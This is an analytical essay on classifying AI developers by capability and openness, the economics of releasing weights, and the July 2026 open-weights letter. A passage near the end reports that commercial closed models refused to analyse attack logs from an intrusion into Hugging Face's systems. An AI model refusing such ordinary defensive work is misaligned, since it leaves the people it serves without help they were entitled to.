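# Types of AI developer by capability and openness, and whether each should be regulated differently

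## How AI developers can be sorted by capability and openness

AI developers are the organisations that train artificial intelligence models. They include large companies such as OpenAI and Google, as well as start-ups, universities and non-profit institutes. Two differences between them often come up in debates about regulation. Capability is how close a developer's best model comes to the strongest models the public can use, and openness is how much of a model its developer releases. A law written for a company that sells access to one of the world's best models through a website can be very badly suited to a university group that publishes everything about a small one.

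The models at issue are mostly general-purpose models that write text and computer code. Such a model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so openness depends mainly on who can get them. A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls or approves, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

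Sorting AI developers by capability and openness gives four types. Frontier developers have a best model within about a year of the strongest public ones. They are closed if they keep that model's weights private and open if they publish them. Developers whose best model is further behind are closed or open non-frontier developers, depending on whether they publish its weights.

A literature search found no standard four-way typology of this kind. The grid combines two mostly separate lines of research, one on how to define a "frontier" model and one on degrees of openness. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) is a partial precedent. It split ten developers into open and closed and compared how much each disclosed, but did not sort them by capability.

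### Stand-ins for capability

People who follow the field can usually name the frontier models easily. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven for May 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The list doesn't include a measure that separates these seven from other models. A law needs such a measure, and lawmakers have used several proxies.

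The most common way to sort developers by capability is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a developer can estimate this number before training and verify it afterwards, and that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk that lawmakers care about. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so capable models begin to appear below any fixed threshold. US export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by theoretical operations per second, but commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly before the metric itself became outdated.

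AI models with similar capabilities can already differ greatly in the computation used to train them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 only 5.8 × 10^24, about 86 times fewer, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. Even so, Grok 4 is almost certainly above the threshold of 10^25 operations in EU law and Kimi K2.5 below it. GPT-4, from March 2023, is also above the threshold, despite scoring 22 points less than Kimi K2.5.

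Sorting by compute can also put too many models in the frontier group. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, far more than anyone would call frontier models. And outsiders often have no compute figure to use. Epoch AI, for example, gives no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Test results measure capability more directly. They usually come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule about how to train models cannot depend on their scores. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. The difference may arise because developers can prepare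 for questions they have seen, or because the private tests happen to cover skills in which open models are weaker.

A single score also doesn't show that a model can be better at some tasks than others. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes first in a blind vote on website code but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, so whether Moonshot had caught up by then depends on the task.

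A model's size is a poor substitute for testing its capability. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion weights.

A training-cost threshold serves a different purpose, which is to keep small firms outside a rule. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the price of computing has fallen steeply over time. If a developer trained a covered model again a few years later, the model could still exceed the compute threshold but cost less than $100 million, and the developer would drop out of the category.

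A regulator can find a company's revenue and research spending in its accounts, but sorting developers by these figures misplaces rich firms with ordinary models. Nvidia makes its money from chips and Meta from advertising, so both would pass any revenue test whatever their models could do. Meta would have passed in 2025, even though its Llama 4 models fell short of expectations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A young laboratory with one excellent model and few customers would fail such a test.

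The legal paper also considers a more ambitious "epistemic" definition, under which a model counts as frontier until regulators understand it well. American chemicals law already works roughly this way. A substance is new if it is missing from the government's list, and a manufacturer needs permission to make it. The attraction is that models would leave the category automatically as they became familiar. Somebody would still have to decide when a model is familiar enough, probably using one of the proxies above.

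Test results seem the best of these for sorting developers after the fact. The grid uses them wherever they exist and converts scores into time, based on when the frontier was at the same level.

### From a closed model to a fully open one

Openness comes in degrees, although it looks easier to measure than capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, acknowledges that openness has no single agreed definition. The two best-known schemes, from the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation, are both based on which components a developer releases and under what licence.

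At the closed end, only the developer's staff can use the model. The developer keeps full control of it, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Next is hosted access, where customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and the model runs on the developer's machines. Anyone who pays can probe the model's behaviour, and a rival can train another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The developer still controls nearly everything else. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can update safety filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut down the service. It can also choose its customers. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered the models with their strongest hacking abilities only to selected organisations, so that those organisations could fix their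 software first.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the developer no longer has sole control over how the model behaves. Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when users mean well, as Özcan and colleagues describe, and standard tests often miss the damage. Because the developer hosts the model, it can still inspect the training examples, test the altered copy and delete it.

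A developer gives up the most control over a model when it releases the weights, even under a restrictive licence. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has such a licence. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. The licence also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. Meta has no technical means of enforcing these legal terms. Its earlier weights allegedly ended up in Chinese military work despite a licence that prohibited it. Özcan and colleagues use this case to argue that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what the licence allows.

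A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back. It does not see who runs the copies or for what purpose. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to adopt it. Users can also strip out refusals and filters and pass the altered model on. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove any hidden marker that would identify text or images as machine-made. The main remaining restraint is hardware. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and altering these models takes serious computing power. That restraint is weakening. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the 816-billion-parameter model running on two Apple desktop computers. Fine-tuning a model of that size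 takes considerably more computing power than running it, so the argument still partly holds.

A developer that releases a model under a permissive licence also gives up most of its legal control over how the model is used. Epoch AI classes the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted.

A fully open release adds the training code and the data, or detailed information about the data. The developer's training method is then no longer secret, so competitors can rebuild the model or improve on the method, and critics can look for copyrighted or biased material in the data. Few developers go this far. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Olmo 3 models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and the Swiss model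 Apertus share the top score of 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a hosted model, scores 6.

The grid classifies developers as open if their model weights are downloadable, because developers lose practical control of a model once others can download it. The term "open frontier developer" therefore almost never refers to a fully open developer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

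The latest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka calculates an open-weight model's lag at release as D − T, where D is the date its developer published the weights and T is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scores 337 on the index that Raschka uses, a version of Artificial Analysis's tests built for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level at the start of September, and Moonshot published its model's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No open model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date. A cut-off of three months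 instead of a year would have excluded every open-weight developer from the frontier, though Moonshot would have missed it by only a couple of days.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags.

| Measured on | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
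| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The gap is wider in hacking ability, which matters more to regulators than most skills. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and estimated that it was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

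AISI's figures suggest that the gap is narrowing, at least in that field, but the overall trend is less clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In Raschka's series, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025 and Ergo 175 days in December 2026. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking mid-year company blog post, extended a line of best fit on another Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka counted 93 days on that date. The indexes differ, but a gap of zero seems unlikely on any of them.

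All these lags compare publicly available models. Developers also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is therefore probably longer than three months, but outsiders cannot measure how much longer.

### Who sits where

The table classifies twelve developers as of late 2026, each by its strongest model. Some of the evidence dates from spring or summer, but a model that was at the frontier in spring is still less than a year behind it in December, so its developer would qualify even if it had released nothing since. This applies to OpenAI and Google. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), a comparison from 30 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with a score of 60 and Google's model scored 57.

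| Developer | Type | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 leads public models, December 2026 | Raschka |
| OpenAI | Closed frontier | GPT-5.5 leads, April 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Google | Closed frontier | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three points behind, April 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Moonshot | Open frontier | Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, December 2026 | Raschka |
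| Amazon | Open frontier | Ergo 177 days behind, December 2026 | Raschka |
| Meta | Open frontier | Weights of Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta |
| DeepSeek | Open frontier | V4 Pro scores 53, August 2026 | Willison |
| Alibaba | Open frontier | Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52, August 2026 | Willison |
| Mistral | Open, borderline frontier | Mistral Large 3 on a list of frontier models, May 2026 | Sexton |
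| Nvidia | Open non-frontier (tentative) | Nemotron 3 Ultra far behind on one test, October 2026 | Riley |
| Ai2 | Open non-frontier (tentative) | Small, fully open Olmo 3 models | Artificial Analysis |
| Cohere | Closed non-frontier (tentative) | Hosted Command model, 2023 | Bommasani and colleagues |

DeepSeek and Alibaba can be placed by comparing their models with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In August, DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the same score as GLM-5.2, and Alibaba's small Qwen model scored one point lower. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had matched GLM-5.2 in June to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. By that comparison, if neither company released anything better before December, both were roughly nine months behind by then, which puts them just inside the line.

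The evidence for the lower half of the table is weaker. Mistral, a French company known for publishing weights, is there because of a list that gives no scores. Mistral Large 3 dates from December 2025, so on that model alone, Mistral would qualify now only if it had been level with the frontier a year ago. Nvidia scored 27.2 on a test of office tasks, against 61.8 for Muse Spark Open, but this is only one test, and Meta ran the comparison. Ai2's models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, but Qwen 3.8 27B shows that size is an unreliable guide to capability, so their place among non-frontier models is a presumption.

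Cohere's classification is the least certain. Bommasani and colleagues counted it among the closed developers three years ago, and since 2024 it has published some weights for non-commercial use. There are probably a great many closed non-frontier developers, but they are generally hard to document because outsiders have little reason to test an ordinary model that they cannot download.

### Developers that straddle the lines

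Sorting developers by their strongest model hides the fact that some release both open and closed models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, with open weights, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150 respectively. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma, and released its fourth generation in April 2026 under a restricted licence. Both companies count as closed frontier developers under this sorting, but like Moonshot, they cannot recall the weights they have published. A rule for closed developers that relied on monitoring customers would not work for gpt-oss.

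Alibaba mixes open and closed releases more evenly. Its Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in March 2026, was available only through a programming interface and outscored the open Qwen3 model of July 2025. Under the strongest-model rule, those two models would have made Alibaba a closed developer, but Qwen 3.8 appears to make it open again.

In 2023, Amazon's Titan Text was a closed model, and Amazon scored 12 out of 100 for transparency, the lowest of the ten developers that Bommasani and colleagues rated. In 2026, Amazon has the strongest open-weight model in the United States.

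Meta switched between closed and open releases twice in 2026. It was known in AI for publishing the weights of its Llama models, up to and including Llama 4 in 2025. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. In August it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported on the 10th. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark, in a version built on the August release with extra safety training to make up for the absence of Meta's own filters. That release turned Meta from a closed frontier developer into an open one in a day, although its staff and revenue were the same and its model was very nearly the same.

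## What each type of developer gains from regulation, and what it is expected to say

Since publishing the weights of Muse Spark in October 2026, Meta has had a reason to oppose any law requiring developers to monitor their users, which it could have obeyed while the model was closed. An observer who knows a developer's type can similarly guess whether it has reason to oppose many other rules, and then what arguments it will use in public.

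What a developer gains from regulation, and what it can be expected to say about it, depends at least as much on how it earns its money and on its size as on its type. For example, Nvidia and Ai2 both publish the weights of models that are behind the frontier, but Nvidia sells chips and Ai2 is a non-profit institute.

### Compliance costs that weigh more on small firms

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a firm of any size, because every firm has to write a safety policy, commission outside tests and answer the regulator's letters. If this costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 25%, which may be enough to drive it out of business.

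The large developer can even profit from the rule. If the rule drives out small rivals with a combined annual revenue of $200 million, and half of that business moves to the large developer at a 30% profit margin, the large developer gains $30 million a year, while the rule costs it $5 million.

This arithmetic is behind most accusations of regulatory capture, or regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs. Critics usually accuse closed frontier developers of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments will pass rules only those developers can afford. A rule with a fixed cost amounts to capture only if it also applies to their rivals and benefits the public too little to justify it. If the rule in the example exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, and the large developer would pay $5 million and gain no customers. A large developer that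 supports such a rule is not raising its small rivals' costs, although it may still hope to burden another large developer that publishes weights.

An exemption can also be a form of regulatory capture. If open developers, some of which are very large companies, persuade a government to regulate downloadable models more lightly, they gain an advantage over closed developers. Closed developers are usually the ones accused of capture because they ask for rules more often.

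### Firms that profit when models are cheap

Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. AI models and chips are complements. Suppose an insurer pays $1.00 each time a model processes a claim, of which 60 cents goes to the model's developer and 40 cents to the supplier of computing. If the insurer switches to an equally good open model, it no longer pays the 60 cents. If it then processes three times as many claims, its spending on computing rises from 40 cents to $1.20 for every dollar it used to spend in total. The developer loses all its income from the insurer, while the supplier of computing earns more if use grows at all.

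Nvidia describes a similar strategy in its annual filing, where it says it has sped up its open releases "in support of market development" and that companies and governments can use the models to run applications on its platform. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2025 that open models were bringing large enterprises into AI because those companies want to build their own software, CIO Dive reported. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, says Nvidia also benefits because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will have less money to spend on the chips they are designing themselves if customers move to free models.

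Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers, so it has little reason to take sides against them. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* quotes Huang as saying, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open." He is less neutral about Chinese models. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he defended American companies' freedom to use them, while OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers, warned Washington that China's open models threaten the American lead. Huang argued that open models introduce more people to AI and that many of them will still pay for closed services. Nvidia gains from the use of both open and closed models, provided they run on its chips.

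Meta's interest is less direct, because it sells advertisers screen space rather than models. A cheap, good model lowers the cost of the assistants and features that keep people on Meta's apps, where they see advertisements. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts Meta, which uses models to reach other goals, with OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model. Fortune (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers.

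The remark was probably less true by late 2026. Meta now offers access to Muse models through a programming interface, and the Muse Spark Open licence requires larger hosting companies to negotiate with Meta. Meta still earns most of its money from advertising, but it could now lose some revenue to free copies of its models.

Cloud providers rent out the computers that models run on, so they too sell a complement. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. IBM does the same with its Granite models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) summarises a theoretical result by Leisten (2025) that opening a model can be profitable if services such as hosting earn enough profit. The strategy's weakness is that a competing cloud can host the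 same weights, which is presumably why Meta's licence has its $20 million clause.

### Giving weights away from behind

A developer whose model trails in quality cannot charge much for access, so it gives up little revenue by publishing the weights. For example, if the leading closed model earns $10 billion a year and a weaker one could earn $50 million, the leader would risk 200 times as much revenue by publishing. The trailing developer may also gain thousands of users who would never have paid for a second-rate service.

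Meta's return to open releases in August 2026 fits this pattern. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Free weights can also attract many users. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Trade restrictions may give Chinese developers another reason to publish. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* connects the popularity of their open models with these restrictions.

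The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* describes free, open models as underused. Many engineering teams don't know the latest ones or assume that they are less safe. Closed providers can also offer contractual assurances, and the Chinese origin of many open models puts some customers off. Open and closed models still seem to compete. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that their market shares change with their relative price and capability.

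If developers publish weights mainly because they are behind, they would probably stop publishing them, and stop arguing for openness, once they catch up.

### What economic models say about who opens

Several economists have tried to model these choices formally. In Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm looks at the best existing open model and decides whether to build a better one. If it does, it can publish the new model at once or keep it private for a while. Publishing lets outsiders improve the model, while keeping it private brings revenue now. The firm publishes when its lead over existing open models is small.

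In this model, mid-sized firms are the most likely to publish their AI models. Small firms with few products that could use the AI model prefer immediate revenue, while firms that dominate such products have so many engineers that outside help adds little. A firm with a large lead also gains from anything that weakens open rivals, including lobbying. Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to deriving the capture argument from openness. Habibi also ran a regression on 86 real AI models and found that for-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely to publish theirs. A sample of that size can show a pattern but provides little evidence about the reasons for it.

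*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes two companies and a regulator. One company builds a general AI model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other adapts it to a particular use, which costs less the more open the model is, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold, θ, above which a model counts as open. A developer whose model falls below the threshold bears an extra cost, p, because it misses the exemptions for open models.

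With no regulation, developers of strong models choose to stay closed, because a strong model earns good money without anyone else's improvements. For a developer that would otherwise keep its model closed, meeting the threshold pays only if

p > θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀].

Here α₀ is the model's performance at release, α₁ is its performance after adaptation, and δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. ε is the reputation the developer gains from openness per unit of performance, and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance.

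Suppose the threshold is halfway up the scale, the revenue share is one half, the reputational gain is 0.1, the running cost is 0.01 and adaptation adds nothing. The penalty must then exceed about 0.7 for an AI model with a performance of 1, and about 3.5 for one with a performance of 5. Revenue equals performance in this formal model, so the penalty must exceed about 70% of the AI model's revenue. The figure is so high partly because Qiu and colleagues assume that the cost of documenting and safely releasing an AI model grows in proportion to its performance. If that cost grew more slowly, the figure would be lower, but strong models would still need larger penalties than weak ones.

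A penalty that is too small does harm without making the model more open, because the developer pays it and stays closed. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues find rules that benefit both the developer and the company that adapts its model only when the model is weak. When the model is strong, a rule can at most transfer money from the developer to the other company. Their analysis suggests that an exemption for open models would mostly attract developers some way behind the frontier, while the leaders would accept the cost of not qualifying as a business expense. But the analysis includes no competing developers, and it leaves out the safety risks of stronger models, which are the main reason people propose restricting open weights.

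Jamison and Yu start from the choices developers have made. Using data from Hugging Face, they estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. In their account, long-term benefits cover the rest. Outsiders build on a published model, its owner learns from their work, and the next model is better and attracts more users. The estimate of the long-term benefit is partly a residual, because Jamison and Yu assume that developers' choices were profitable and set the cost of openness so that their model reproduces those choices. If a developer had published its weights out of conviction or by mistake, the method would count it as expecting large future profits.

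Customers also become used to a model, and Xu and colleagues study how that affects openness. In their analysis, a company builds a product on one developer's model in the first period, then either stays or switches to a new rival's model in the second. The company has more reason to stay if it has used the first model a lot, because it has learned how to adapt it. But the more the first developer has published, the easier the rival's model also is to adapt, which makes switching more attractive. At equal fees, the company stays if kQ ≥ η, where Q is its use of the first model in the first period, k is how much it learns from each unit of use, and η is the first developer's openness.

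If customers learn little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee for its hosted service and lets customers leave. If they learn somewhat more, it keeps the high fee and withholds information. If they learn a lot, it cuts the fee so that they use the model heavily, and it can then be more open without losing them.

A law that demands full openness can therefore backfire. In one of the paper's numerical settings, the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5 and full openness is 1.5. With k at 0.25, the developer does best with the low fee and an openness of about 1.29. If the law requires 1.5, the customer will leave whatever the fee, so the developer charges 2.5 until then. The customer's investment in adapting the model falls from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period. It rises from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second, because the rival's model has become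 easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss in welfare is larger than the later gain. They find that a mandate does no harm in other cases, and that the trap can disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to the rival's model. They also assume that the competing models are about equally capable, so the result applies better to two frontier developers than to a frontier developer and a weaker one.

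### Expected rhetoric by type

These incentives suggest what each type of developer is likely to say in public. Two rows of the table cover chipmakers and cloud providers, which build models but profit mainly from other people's use of them. Alibaba is both a cloud provider and an open frontier developer. Democratisation here means spreading access to AI and control over it beyond a few companies.

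| Type | Interest | Expected themes | Expected policy requests | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier | Sells access to a scarce product; can afford compliance | Safety and national security | Testing or licensing that also covers open models; action against distillation and Chinese models | It asks to exempt open rivals, or for duties that fall only on itself |
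| Open frontier | Wins users with free weights; cannot monitor or recall copies | Democratisation and competition; for American firms, rivalry with China | Exemptions for open weights; no liability for other people's misuse | It asks for a legal limit on how capable a published model may be |
| Closed non-frontier | Has little money for compliance; often builds on other firms' models | Burden on start-ups | Thresholds that spare small firms | It asks for the same duties for firms of every size |
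| Open non-frontier | Needs models, data and computing for research | Scientific freedom | Research exemptions; publicly funded computing | It asks for permits to publish models like its own |
| Chipmakers | Sell more when people run more models | Wide adoption of open and closed models | Few limits on models or on chip exports | They ask for a cap on training compute |
| Cloud providers | Rent out computers for open and closed models | Customer choice | Freedom to host any model; no duty to police customers | They ask for a duty to check what customers run |

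Closed frontier developers are the hardest to predict because their interests conflict. A rule that covers every capable model may hurt their open rivals more than it hurts them, but one that covers only the very best models hurts them and spares developers with less capable models. Closed frontier developers will therefore probably talk a great deal about danger but prefer duties that they already fulfil or that also apply to their rivals.

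Appeals to rivalry with China do little to distinguish the types of developer, since both closed and open developers make them. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that China's open models endanger the American lead. According to Nolan, Zuckerberg's August essay used the same rivalry to argue that Washington should help American open models compete. The developers' policy requests are more informative because they are nearly opposite. Chinese developers cannot use the rivalry in this form at home, so they can be expected to talk about shared access for all countries instead.

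Start-ups and their investors are likely to repeat the open developers' arguments, because free models lower their costs. The venture-capital firm a16z argues that open source makes it easier to start a company and counteracts market concentration. A start-up that sells only its own closed model has less reason to agree, because free models compete with it.

Developers are also likely to say little about their own revenue. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found that Zuckerberg's essay of more than 6,500 words never mentions advertising. That fits the prediction but is weak evidence, because few companies in any industry defend a policy by explaining how much money it will make them.

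### The limits of reading motives from interests

A developer may profit from a rule and still be right and honest in arguing for it. Whether published weights would help someone build a weapon depends on the weights and the weapon, not on whether OpenAI profits from the answer. People without a model to sell also make the safety argument. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the regulation of open-source AI the most important unresolved issue in the near term. It also cites a poll in which AI experts were split on banning future open models that could be used to create weapons of mass destruction.

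The same applies to Zuckerberg's claim that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. *Open for Business* (2023) answers it on the merits, arguing that even when a model is as open as possible, only those with a great deal of money, almost always large companies, have the resources to build one from scratch or run one at scale. That would be a serious objection even if Meta earned nothing from openness. It is weaker now that people can run a near-frontier model on two desktop computers, but building such a model still takes a very rich organisation.

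Founders' beliefs may also influence which type of company they start. Many leaders of closed developers were warning about AI before they had companies to protect. People who fear misuse will probably found companies that keep their weights private, and people who distrust concentrated power will probably found ones that publish them. Both groups will then say what is expected of their type of developer, even though money hasn't influenced their views.

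It is easier to tell whether a developer's statements reflect self-interest or conviction when it changes type under the same leader, as Meta did twice in 2026. In July 2025, about eight months before the closed release of Muse Spark, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In August 2026, with open releases under way again, he was arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Because his statements changed with Meta's release plans, they seem to reflect self-interest more than fixed conviction. But Zuckerberg could have changed his mind and then changed the plans, and Meta is only one company.

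Interest can also explain almost any position after the fact. If Anthropic asks for strict rules, a cynic can say it wants to burden its rivals, and if it asks for mild ones, the cynic can say it wants to save money. Chinese open models are among Meta's closest competitors for users who want free weights, so Meta should want Washington to restrict them. But Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that he did not think such restrictions would be effective. A defender of the interest theory could reply that a ban on Chinese weights would make a later ban on American ones easier. That may well be true, but the theory did not predict his statement, and if defenders keep adding replies like this, no statement could count against it.

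Matching themes are also weak evidence because anyone who draws up such a table in late 2026 has already heard most of the themes. Policy requests are a better test, especially if they would cost the speaker money. If Nvidia asked for a cap on training compute, or Anthropic asked for an exemption that covered Moonshot, self-interest would be a poor explanation.

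## The July 2026 open-weights letter as a test of the expected rhetoric

In July 2026, most large American AI companies took a public position on open weights within about a week. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the American frontier, and officials in Washington were discussing a ban on Chinese models. The main document was an open letter with a public list of signatories, so anyone can compare what each type of developer did with what one would expect from its interests.

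### From 25 signatories to more than 270

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that developers cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. OpenAI's position was more ambiguous. It had warned against distillation, but its spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called open source part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that the company did not describe. The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

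The first version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and that they had the most to gain from a crackdown.

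That pattern lasted about a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature on 25 July. The next day, *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, counted 50 signatories, including Google and the chipmaker AMD. Amazon had joined by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). The final copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories on 3 August. Microsoft has since closed the list, and Anthropic is not on it.

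### The signatories' case

The signatories note that open-source software supports most of the internet and argue that AI should develop in the same way. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a downloaded model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for routine work. This creates competition in cloud services, chips and applications as well as in models, which lowers prices. Customers who hold the weights also avoid depending on a single supplier.

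On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

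That month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the letter's first 25 signatories. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes. The case shows that open weights can help a defender, but not that they help defenders more than attackers overall.

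The letter's passage on distillation surprised Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique for improving and testing models, and want governments to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions. This position suits start-ups that train small models on the answers of large ones more than it suits OpenAI, whose models competitors have good reason to distil.

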